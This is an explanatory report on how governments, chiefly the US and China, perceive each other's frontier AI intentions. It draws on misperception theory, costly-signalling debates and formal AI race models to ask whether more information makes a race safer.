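# How governments perceive rival states' frontier AI intentions, and whether information corrects their errors

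## What it means to misperceive a rival's AI aims

Governments base AI policy partly on what they believe rival governments intend to do with AI. A minister who thinks a rival is hurrying to build a system that could dominate the world will want different export controls, budgets and safety rules from one who thinks the rival mainly wants better factories. Either minister may be wrong. Political scientists have studied such mistakes for decades, mostly as a possible cause of war, and much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from that work. Most of the evidence on AI concerns the United States and China. There is little on Russia, European governments or other states, and no particular reason to assume that the same findings apply to them.

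In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Garrison Lovely replied in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission's report contained no evidence for this claim, though he did not claim that China was definitely not racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, wrote in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing.

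In this report, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at nearly all. Definitions of AGI vary, which complicates the 2024 dispute. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) defines AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest minds at every task. Lovely pointed out in Obsolete that matching people and surpassing the best of them are different targets. A Chinese ministry could be working towards human-level systems without having considered superintelligence, and whether it was "racing to AGI" would then depend on which half of the definition a reader used.

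### The terms, applied to the 2024 dispute

An intention is what a government aims to do with AI, while a capability is what its models, chips and institutions enable it to do. Helberg made a claim about intention. The commission's report made a claim about capability when it described the two countries as "neck and neck" across critical technologies, a line quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Intentions also differ from motives. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) makes this distinction in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, using "political intentions" for an adversary's plans towards the status quo and leaving aside the reasons behind them. A Chinese plan to build AGI by a given year would be an intention. The motive might be fear of American chip controls or hope of economic growth, and the plan would look the same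 from outside in either case.

Misperception is a belief about a rival that differs from the facts, whether too alarmed or too relaxed. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) uses the word more broadly, to include miscalculated consequences and misjudged reactions. Accuracy is how well a government's belief about a rival's aims matches those aims. Helberg's belief was inaccurate if China's leaders had no AGI goal in November 2024, but accurate if they had secretly adopted one, even though nothing in the report supported it.

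That last case is why Jervis separates judging a perception by its outcome (whether it turned out true) from judging it by its process (whether it was a reasonable inference at the time). His example is Robert Vansittart, the British official who saw early that Hitler would rearm as fast as possible to overturn the status quo. But it isn't clear that Vansittart reasoned better or had more evidence than the military officials who disagreed with him. Lovely's complaint against the commission is about process, so it would stand even if a Chinese AGI programme were later discovered.

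Congruence is how closely one side's view of a rival's aims matches the rival's own account of them. Researchers can check it without knowing what Beijing truly wants, by comparing Helberg's sentence with what Chinese officials say they are doing. If the match is poor, the American view is wrong, the Chinese account is not candid, or both, and researchers can't tell which from the comparison alone.

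A second-order belief is a belief about what the other side believes. An American commissioner may assume that Beijing will see a US crash programme as a precaution, when Beijing may see it as a bid for domination. Jervis finds that leaders with peaceful aims tend to assume that others know their aims are peaceful. As American troops moved towards the Yalu River during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger of China intervening in self-defence, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed it had no cause for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

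Updating is changing a belief in response to new evidence. In the standard Bayesian account of learning, evidence against a belief should at least lower a person's confidence in it. Yarhi-Milo argues that some decision-makers do not revise their beliefs at all, even when the evidence is good, because it clashes with their theories or is not vivid enough to hold their attention. But failure to update is hard to identify from outside. According to the commission's 2026 report, as Gertz recounts in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, summits between Presidents Trump and Xi had not lessened Chinese efforts to weaken the United States. An observer could call that stubbornness, but it could equally be the right response to meetings that carried little information.

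### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about an AI race usually mix up the answers to four questions:

- Who is ahead?
- What does the rival want?
- How would it use an advantage?
- What does it think we want?

How advanced a country's AI is, how hard the country is pushing, and what it is aiming for are separate questions, and answering one reveals little about the others. A country can be behind but pushing hard, or ahead while caring mostly about industrial robots. Good Chinese models are evidence about who is ahead, but people often cite them as evidence about what the state wants. Lovely, posting as garrison, distinguished between Chinese companies quickly following American companies towards AGI and China racing for it as a country. Calling the competition a "race" also leaves the goal unspecified. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers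 as racing along other axes of progress, partly because of what Beijing's policy favours.

Much of the fear about a rival's AI program comes from how the rival might use a lead, which is a separate question from what it is trying to build. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the assumptions that racing rests on. AGI must be feasible soon. It must give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on everyone else. One's security must depend on who gets that advantage, the usual worry being that an authoritarian state would make its domination permanent. And some other actor must already be racing or be likely to start. Only the last assumption concerns what the rival is trying to build, and someone could accept it and still think that Beijing would use its lead to increase exports.

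Governments can also become suspicious of how a rival will use AI without any race to build it. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that in the years before ChatGPT, serious defence officials in Washington and Beijing were close to convinced that the other side was putting AI on or near the nuclear button. Each side feared what the other would do with systems that everyone knew were brittle. Edelman treats the fear as a kind of hallucination, but he names no officials and cites no documents, so his account is better evidence that the suspicion existed than that it was baseless.

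A rival interprets everything we do in light of what it thinks we want. After the commission's 2024 report came out, China Daily (2024), an English-language state newspaper, cited an American academic's view that the United States appeared to be on the defensive. The commissioners presumably did not mean to give that impression, and we cannot tell from the article what Chinese leaders concluded.

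### Whose belief, and how would anyone know it?

"The United States believes" is often misleading shorthand, because a country's leaders and its intelligence agencies can judge a rival on different evidence. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how the Carter and Reagan administrations read Soviet intentions and how Britain read Nazi Germany's. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies gave priority to the adversary's military inventory, which they had the expertise to count.

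American bodies also differ over China's AI aims. The USCC is a legislative-branch commission that can only make recommendations, according to the page for its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). It and several think tanks warned of a race to AGI. The Trump administration at first seemed more sceptical of AGI and superintelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh observed in The Wire China, though it still spoke of a contest that only one side can win. In November 2026 a joint report from House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), attributed another aim to Beijing, that of making the world depend on Chinese technology by spreading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. China could have both aims, but a policy built to win a race to AGI would do little about dependence on cheap Chinese models.

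Even within one body, a vote measures members' views only roughly. The commissioners approved the 2024 report unanimously, according to the chairman's statement at its release (Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*). But the report contained 32 recommendations, on matters from online shopping to Taiwan, so we cannot tell from the vote how many commissioners shared Helberg's view.

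Public statements are imperfect evidence too, because officials make them for a purpose. Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, dismissed worries about setting off an arms race by telling The Washington Times (2025) that "there basically is one going on right now in the AI space". He may well believe it, but he was also arguing that America should keep pouring resources into AI, and the claim would support that argument whatever he believed. Jervis describes the historian's task as separating a statesman's true beliefs from those he wants others to think he holds. He adds that some people have no definite perception to begin with and develop one to fit what they have already done. For example, a legislator might vote for a crash programme out of party loyalty and only afterwards become certain that China is racing.

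### Why the true aim is so hard to measure

A rival's AI aims are even harder to study than a government's perception of them, because outsiders have to infer those aims from indirect evidence, which is getting scarcer. In 2024, alongside its AGI proposal, the commission asked for a permanent archive of parts of the Chinese internet, because Chinese websites were increasingly removing material that foreign analysts used to study policy. It also asked how far China's growing secrecy was limiting what American intelligence could monitor (USCC). That second request concerned preparations for war and did not mention AI, but analysts of Chinese AI policy rely on the same kind of open sources.

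An observer's public position also affects the evidence it can gather, so a body that has urged an AI race will probably learn less about whether there is one. When Kuiken led a commission delegation to China in July 2026, the first such visit in seven years, he complained that many of the meetings he wanted never happened. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), cites the analyst Denis Simon's explanation that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, so letting technology executives speak frankly to it carries risk for little gain.

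A rival may also have no settled aim, because its ministries disagree or its leaders have put off deciding. Yarhi-Milo declines to judge whether her observers were correct, since she would first have to establish what Nazi and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions to be. Jervis goes further, saying that a state's intentions may be impossible to determine after the fact, even with every relevant record open.

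A state's aims also change, partly in response to what its rivals do. In the Brookings collection of short essays, Ryan Hass argues that the export controls of October 2022 increased the scale and speed of China's drive for technological self-reliance, which he concedes long predated them. If he is right, an American who said in 2021 that China was determined to do without American chips was making a claim that American policy later made truer. The same could happen with AGI. A belief about China's aims that was false in 2024 could lead to a US crash programme, which could push Beijing into starting its own, and an observer in 2028 would then see the original belief as prescient.

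A belief held as a probability is hard to check even when the facts come out. An official who puts the chance of a Chinese AGI drive at 70 per cent is not necessarily mistaken if there turns out to be none. The single case of China cannot show whether the estimate was sound because, as Jervis notes, testing such a judgement takes many similar cases.

### False alarm and false reassurance

A false alarm means believing that a rival has a dangerous aim when it doesn't, and false reassurance means missing a dangerous aim that it does have. Jack Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) describes ways that misperception can lead to war. These include arms races and conflict spirals, which fit false alarms, and failures to prepare or deter, which fit false reassurance.

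A government that overestimates a rival's AI ambitions wastes money, but the other harms are greater. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state in a hurry gives up some safety for speed, which raises the risk of losing control of the system it builds. A race also gives each side a reason to attack before the other finishes, and it can draw in a rival that was not racing. If a government underestimates a rival's ambitions, it may leave the rival's lead unanswered, and the harm depends on what the rival does with that lead. Kuiken appealed to this danger when he told Axios (2025) that everyone is heading for AGI, so the United States has to get there first.

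A state that builds up arms against a rival that isn't aggressive may lose more than money, because the rival may see the build-up and respond. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe. Some people overlook this possibility and think it is easy to choose which error to risk. Jervis quotes Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, describing the view of the senator he then worked for. The senator favored building up arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because if the Russians turned out not to be aggressive, the only loss would be money.

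Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the case for racing as payoffs for two states. If neither races, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does, so a government that accepts them doesn't need to know the rival's intentions. The two philosophers object, partly because racing carries its own risks. Suppose, for illustration, that those risks reduce the value of racing to 1 whatever the rival does. If *p* is the probability that the rival is racing, holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*), and racing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. Now suppose that the winner would dominate the loser, so that holding back while the rival races is worth −10 instead of 0. The threshold falls to about 15 per cent. Two officials can therefore agree on how likely China is to be racing and still disagree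 about whether to race, because they differ over how China would use a win.

Jervis judges that states overestimate others' hostility more often than they underestimate it, with many exceptions. He thinks this happens because threatening acts are dramatic, restraint is easy to overlook, and leaders underrate how menacing their own moves appear. He also warns that scholars study conflicts far more than quiet relationships, so nobody knows how accurate perceptions are when relations stay peaceful. His cases are wars and crises between armed states, which are weak grounds for presuming that any particular alarm about AI is false.

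## Theory: what a state can infer from a rival's words and actions

After years of studying how states come to overestimate or miss a rival's hostility, Jervis had the impression that they overestimate it more often. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he described two ways in which misjudging a rival can lead to war, and the right policy in one case is wrong in the other.

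### The spiral and deterrence models

In the spiral model, two states that would both accept the status quo end up as enemies. Each arms because it fears the other, each takes the other's arms as proof of bad intent, and threats make the fear worse. In the deterrence model, one state wants to overturn the status quo. It looks for weakness, and concessions meant to calm it encourage it to demand more.

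According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models a government adopts a policy that leads to war because it wrongly expects the policy to make the other side comply. One mistake is to threaten a frightened state that concessions would have calmed, which can turn it into an enemy. The opposite mistake is to make concessions to an aggressor that a threat would have restrained, which can embolden it.

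Suppose Washington tightens its controls on AI chips. Someone who applies the spiral model will worry that this could provoke the crash programme Washington fears. Someone who applies the deterrence model will assume that Beijing already wants dominance, and will worry more about what Beijing would conclude if chip exports continued.

Jervis noticed that the Cold War strategists on either side of this argument disagreed mainly about what the Soviet Union wanted, not so much about values or how international politics works. He complained that the spiral theorists mostly assumed that Moscow was a status quo power acting out of fear, and offered little or no evidence for it. An official can't use either side's model to find out what China wants from AI, because the models only show what happens if the official guesses wrong.

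Later work refined both models. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera objects that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral, which he thinks stunted research. He counts any conflict that feeds on itself as a spiral and traces only one of his three types to the security dilemma. Jervis added to the deterrence model in *Deterrence and Perception*, arguing that a threat can misfire when the two sides disagree about how much the punishment would hurt or how likely it is. The target may even want what the other side intends as punishment. For instance, a Chinese planner who wants local firms to buy local chips might privately welcome an American embargo.

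### Fitting evidence to belief

Jervis's other main finding was that people fit new information into what they already believe. He didn't regard this as stupidity, because most evidence about a rival is ambiguous and nobody can interpret a new data centre or a minister's speech without some theory of the rival's aims. But a person with a strong theory can make almost anything fit it. If China opens an AI safety institute, an official who thinks Beijing wants dominance may call it public relations, while a colleague who thinks Beijing is cautious may see it as proof of that caution.

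Prior beliefs should affect how people read ambiguous evidence, so neither official is necessarily biased. It is hard to say how much prior beliefs should matter, but Bayes' rule gives an answer if one is willing to assign probabilities to everything involved.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. An official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival seeks dominance through AI. Call such a state hostile and any other state benign. The rival's leader then gives a speech promising that its AI will serve all humanity. Speeches are cheap, so the official thinks that 60 per cent of benign states would give one and 50 per cent of hostile states would too. The chance that the rival is hostile, given the speech, is the share of all speech-givers who are hostile:

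(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.15 / 0.57 ≈ 26 per cent.

The speech has barely changed the official's mind, and that is the correct response to it.

Now suppose the rival lets foreign inspectors into its largest data centres. The official thinks 40 per cent of benign states would do this but only 5 per cent of hostile ones, because inspectors would probably find a hostile state's programme. The official's estimate that the rival is hostile becomes 0.015 / 0.295, or about 5 per cent. A second official who started at 80 per cent and accepts the same figures reaches 0.04 / 0.12, or about 33 per cent. The two still disagree after seeing the same strong evidence, although neither has made a mistake.

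| | Prior of 30% | Prior of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| After the cheap signal | 26% | 77% |
| After the costly signal | 5% | 33% |
| After no costly signal | 40% | 86% |

A signal's effect on an official's estimate depends on how much likelier a benign state is to send it than a hostile one. A benign state is 1.2 times as likely to give the speech and eight times as likely to offer inspections. The burden of sending a signal matters only if it deters hostile states more than benign ones. Inspections burden benign states too, so most of them in this example don't offer any. A rival's failure to offer inspections therefore raises the first official's estimate of the chance that it is hostile only from 30 to 40 per cent.

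In the same example, bias could also affect the estimate of how likely a hostile state is to allow inspections. Suppose the second official hears about the inspections and then decides that a hostile state would have allowed them 30 per cent of the time, as a trick. The estimated chance that the rival is hostile then falls only from 80 to 75 per cent, instead of to 33. The official might be right about the trick, and there is no record of past AI rivals to check the figure against. But if the official would have said 5 per cent the day before, they are now interpreting the evidence to fit their belief, as Jervis described. Writing the figures down before the signal arrives would at least expose the change.

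### Rosato's case that intentions stay hidden

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, doubts that great powers send each other signals as informative as the inspections. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. He laid out the steps of this argument in a 2015 policy brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

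Rosato starts from the secrecy of intentions, by which he means plans about threatening or using force over the medium to long term. He argues that even in a democracy only a handful of people know these plans, and that they want to keep them secret and can lie if pressed. This premise is strong for war plans but weaker for AI, because a state can't train frontier models with a handful of people. How much outsiders can see of such a programme is a technical question. The premise best fits the question of how a government would use an AI lead, which perhaps a few leaders have discussed, if anyone has.

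Rosato doubts that observers can infer a rival's intentions from what kind of state it is. He argues that historians who have the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony. Even a correct answer would not help much, since a state that only wants security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. He is just as sceptical that shared ideology or democracy is a sign of peaceful plans. By his count, Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War.

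He thinks a state's actions reveal its intentions no better than its words do. Great powers rarely cut their arms much, because that would leave them vulnerable and make them seem to lack resolve. Buying defensive weapons doesn't prove peaceful intentions either, because governments can't agree on which weapons are defensive, as they found at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. This problem is probably worse for AI, where a model that finds software flaws can help to patch or exploit them. Joining an institution is weak evidence of a state's intentions when the institution can't punish members who break its rules. Past behaviour is informative only if the leader, the leader's goals and the circumstances have stayed the same.

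States also have reasons to mislead. An aggressor wants to look peaceful to lull its victims, and a peaceful state may want to look dangerous to deter aggressors. Rosato thinks hostile and benign states behave so similarly that nearly every signal resembles the speech in the Bayes example.

His last premise is the one he takes most seriously. Even if a government could be sure what a rival intends now, it could not be sure of the rival's future intentions, because new leaders may come to power, or the same leaders may change their minds as technology and the balance of power shift. In the Bayes example, the official who put the chance of hostility at 5 per cent after the inspections might also think a benign rival has a 20 per cent chance of turning hostile within ten years. The chance of facing a hostile rival in ten years is then about 24 per cent, nearly where the official started.

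Rosato concludes that if China completes its rise, intense competition with the United States is "virtually inevitable".

### The reply from Glaser and Kydd

In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (International Security, 2015), four scholars replied to Rosato. Two of them, Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, hold that costly signals can reveal intentions. Kydd's earlier paper, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), gives the clearest account of the theory behind this view.

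Kydd defines trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other when they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. An untrustworthy state should accept less risk because it would rather exploit its partner, and so gains less from mutual cooperation than a trustworthy state does. If a gesture is risky enough to deter an untrustworthy state but not a trustworthy one, making it shows that a state is trustworthy.

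Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, call the dispute over the security dilemma one of the most intractable in international relations. By their summary, optimists claim that benign states should always be able to find signals "costly enough to be credible, but not too costly to risk sending". Rosato doubts that such signals exist, because a gesture large enough to convince a rival would leave the state that made it vulnerable.

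But Rosato's evidence is that great powers seldom show meaningful restraint. That would explain why they so often remain uncertain about each other's intentions, but it doesn't mean a rival would learn nothing if a great power did show restraint. In the Bayes example, most benign states never offer inspections, yet an offer is still very informative.

Kydd and Rosato both use the end of the Cold War to support their views. Kydd applies his model to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West. Rosato's later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, lists the Soviet Union and the United States in 1985–90 among the cases in which two states supposedly trusted each other but were acutely uncertain. Both could be right if Gorbachev greatly changed American beliefs without making anyone sure.

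Much of the disagreement is therefore about how sure a government needs to be. Rosato argues that states can't be confident that their peers are peaceful, and infers that they must compete. But an official choosing an AI policy rarely needs confidence. Rosato treats a 5 per cent chance of hostility the same as a 50 per cent chance, and the difference matters for most decisions. For example, an official who would back a crash programme only if the chance of a hostile rival were above 15 per cent can oppose it at 5 per cent without being certain that the rival is peaceful.

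Optimists also argue that weak clues add up. Rosato discusses this claim in the chapter *Against Optimism*, along with the claims that states sometimes get first-hand information about each other and that declarations, interests and actions can be reliable guides. With the invented figures, eleven or twelve speeches provide as much evidence as one offer of inspections. But this assumes that the speeches are independent, and they would not be if one propaganda department wrote them all. Once a government has decided to deceive, its twelfth reassuring speech is no harder to give than its first. Clues from different sources, such as budgets, hiring and exports, are harder to fake together, so they provide stronger evidence when combined.

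Cheap talk may also be more informative than the example suggests. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* models how costless statements can change perceptions of intentions. Theorists often say that words count when a government stakes its reputation on them, but Trager points to German statements to Russia that were too noncommittal to put much of Germany's reputation at stake.

On balance, Rosato's case is strong for the distant future and for plans that only a few leaders know. It is weaker for the next few years and for anything a state must do on a large scale, and most AI policy involves both.

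### The game in *Demonstrating Restraint*

Kydd's result depends on peaceful states being more willing than aggressive ones to make sacrifices to reassure others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a case involving AI in which they aren't. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival, which they call trampling. They worry that a rival that expected to be trampled might start a preventive war, even at the risk of nuclear escalation. They accept that such an advantage may be impossible, and that a frightened government might still act as if it were certain.

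Their game has two players. State A is developing powerful AI, and State B is its rival. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, meaning whether it would gain anything by trampling B. B doesn't know this and has only a prior probability. The game then has three moves:

1. A makes a promise of restraint and chooses *m*, the penalty it will suffer if it breaks the promise.
2. B sees the promise and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, the game ends.
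3. If B has held back, A obtains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B starts a preventive war | −*c* | −*c* |
| A exploits its advantage | *V*<sub>D</sub> − *m* if aggressive, −*m* if restrained | −*V*<sub>B</sub> |
| A does not exploit its advantage | 0 | 0 |

Here *c* is the cost of war, *V*<sub>D</sub> is what an aggressive A gains from domination, and *V*<sub>B</sub> is what B loses by it. B would rather fight than be at A's mercy, so *V*<sub>B</sub> is larger than *c*. Suppose *c* is 2, *V*<sub>D</sub> is 10 and *V*<sub>B</sub> is 20, which are also invented figures.

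Without a promise, B attacks if it thinks the chance that A is aggressive is above *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, which is 10 per cent. With a promise, B considers what an aggressive A would do at the last move. Breaking the promise would give A 10 − *m*, and keeping it would give 0. If the penalty, *m*, is at least 10, even an aggressive A keeps its word, so B can safely hold back. The promise is credible exactly when *V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*.

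Restrained and aggressive states both make this promise, so B learns nothing about A's intentions from it. The penalty keeps B safe whatever A intends, even if B still believes A is aggressive. The inspections in the Bayes example, by contrast, worked by changing the official's belief.

In the basic game, a promise can't reveal A's type, because an aggressive A always promises too. It gets a war and a payoff of −2 if it refuses, and at least 0 if it promises, because it can always keep its word. Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive A may think it dangerous to leave its advantage unused, because B could catch up. If the loss it expects from that danger, *r*, is at least as large as the cost of war, and the penalty is at least *V*<sub>D</sub> + *c* (12 in the example), then an aggressive A would rather fight now than promise. Only a restrained A then promises, so B can tell the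 two types apart, but an aggressive A reveals itself only by accepting a war.

Costs that A pays whatever happens later, which economists call sunk costs, don't help B tell an aggressive A from a restrained one. An aggressive A gains more from avoiding a preventive war, because it expects to dominate later, so it will pay anything that a restrained A would pay. Kydd's condition fails, and both types are equally likely to send the signal, so under Bayes' rule B should ignore it, however large the cost. The same goes for costs that A commits to paying in instalments.

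A deposit works better. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment. Like the penalty, the deposit holds back an aggressive A if it is worth at least *V*<sub>D</sub>.

Making any penalty that large is difficult. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals for AI as statements or actions whose sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down. Patell and Guest doubt that such harm would restrain a state that had just acquired overwhelming power. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if America benefits. Other governments would have lost most of their means of retaliating. A sum of money that looks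 enormous today could be trivial to a country once powerful AI had transformed its economy, and a dominant state might use force to recover its deposit.

The most secure promise would remove the option, for example by ensuring that American AI systems lacked the dangerous capabilities or reliably refused to use them against other countries. But B would need to verify this for every system it knew about and be sure there were no others.

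Patell and Guest also formalise Rosato's worry about future intentions. Suppose that A is restrained today but has a probability *p* of becoming aggressive before it gains its advantage. B then holds back only if *p* is at most *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, or 10 per cent in the example. They apply this result to promises backed by a penalty, but it needs a qualification there, because a penalty of 10 restrains any leader who values domination at 10 or less, whether that leader was always aggressive or became so recently. The promise is at risk only if later leaders value domination at more than the penalty.

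### Why doubt about capabilities can keep the peace

The formal game assumes that A will certainly get a decisive advantage, which is the hardest case for reassurance. Patell and Guest think a real rival would doubt whether such an advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to trample others. Each doubt lowers B's estimate of the chance of disaster, so A has less to prove.

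Suppose that, in the game, B sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that A will gain it if so, and a 30 per cent chance that A would then exploit it. The chance that all three happen is 7.5 per cent, below the 10 per cent at which B would attack, so B waits without needing any promise from A. If B became certain that A would gain the advantage but learned nothing new about A's intentions, the figure would rise to 30 per cent and B would attack. B may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case A's restraint only has to last until then.

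Doubt about capabilities can also have the opposite effect, because a government that overestimates a rival's progress may attack a programme that would never have succeeded. The model also treats each government as a single calculating actor with known payoffs, a strong assumption when officials may disagree about whether AGI is even a meaningful term.

### Whether more information makes a race safer

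In the example above, accurate information about capabilities causes a war. Researchers use race models to study a different danger, that competitors will neglect safety in order to win, and whether knowing each other's capabilities would reduce it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first true AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, always wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a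 disaster.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level *s*. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning in place of another team is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes disaster likelier when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. These effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if μ/(*en*) is above 1.

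If every team knows every capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap between the top two teams, Δ. The second team could overtake a leader with safety *s* by cutting its own safety to slightly below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as the leader's safety is no more than Δ/*e*. When enmity is at its maximum (*e* = 1) and the gap is 0.2, the leader runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster to stay ahead.

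There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take risks, since they need to, and strong ones can afford to be careful. Putting some values into the formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
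| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the safest case is always the one in which teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. They call this "the curse of too much information". Knowing both capabilities can be safer or more dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the other conditions. When μ is large and each team knows only its own capability, a risky winner is unlikely, because both teams would have to be weak. If each team knows both capabilities, a risky winner only requires the two capabilities to be close, which is more likely.

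The rule that the highest score always wins is a strong assumption, because research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it. They keep the same trade-off for two states but let the weaker state win sometimes. The chance that state *i* wins, with performance *k* equal to capability minus safety, is

e<sup>*mk<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / (e<sup>*mk<sub>i</sub>*</sup> + e<sup>*mk<sub>j</sub>*</sup>),

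where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6, and over 99 per cent if *m* is 30. *Racing to the Precipice* is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

It is still at least as safe for states to know nobody's capability as to know only their own. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small cut in safety greatly raises the chance of winning. But the effect of learning the rival's capability now depends on *m*. If the states discover that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they discover that they are close, they cut corners on safety. When leads are very decisive and enmity is high, the second effect is stronger, so openness makes the race more dangerous. When luck matters more, openness makes it safer. In the example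 that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the effect of openness reverses at an *m* of about 6.

They give four historical examples. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States hurried its own delayed satellite programme. They take this as a case of openness making a close race riskier. South Africa's secret nuclear programme did not set off such a race. Because the four cases were chosen to fill the four cells of a table, they can show how the model works but can't test it.

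In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, the race becomes riskier whatever the states know, because a state's caution slows only that state but makes both safer. This second case seems closer to AI, where a losing laboratory's systems could also escape control.

Nobody knows what *m*, which measures how reliably better performance produces a win, is for frontier AI. It might be high near the finish if the first state to build AGI would pull irreversibly ahead, but AI research still involves a good deal of luck, which would lower it. So the models don't support a general rule that governments should conceal their AI capabilities, or that they should reveal them.

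### Why learning a rival's aims is different

None of these results show that governments are better off not knowing each other's intentions, because in both race models enmity is fixed and known to every state. The states know how bad losing would be but are uncertain about who is likely to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues place their work among studies of uncertainty about capabilities, separate from work on how states misjudge a rival's intent, and *Misperception and the Causes of War* also distinguishes the two kinds of mistake.

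News about intentions would mainly change how bad losing seems. If two equally suspicious governments with full knowledge of each other's capabilities learned that a rival's victory would be only half as bad as they had feared, *e* would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the risk of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent, as the second and third rows of the table show. If they learned instead that the rival was more hostile than they had thought, the information would make the race itself more dangerous, although a threatened state might still want it for other reasons, such as strengthening its defences.

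Beliefs about enmity can also determine whether a capability gap is dangerous. In the related model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that has fallen behind won't use a risky technology until it catches up, if the two sides are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. So information that China is far behind in AI could reassure or alarm Washington, depending on how much Beijing would mind losing.

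Information about intentions also matters for whether states race at all. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the pursuit of superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which every state would prefer mutual restraint and will race only if it expects others to. By contrast, under the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave for the case for racing, those expectations made no difference to a state's choice. If Katzke and Futerman are right, mistaken beliefs about intentions could be enough to start a race that neither side wants. But their argument assumes that states put survival first, and whether a particular rival does so is disputed.

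Information about a rival's capabilities also stays accurate longer than information about its intentions, because leaders can change their plans in an afternoon but can't double their supply of advanced chips that quickly.

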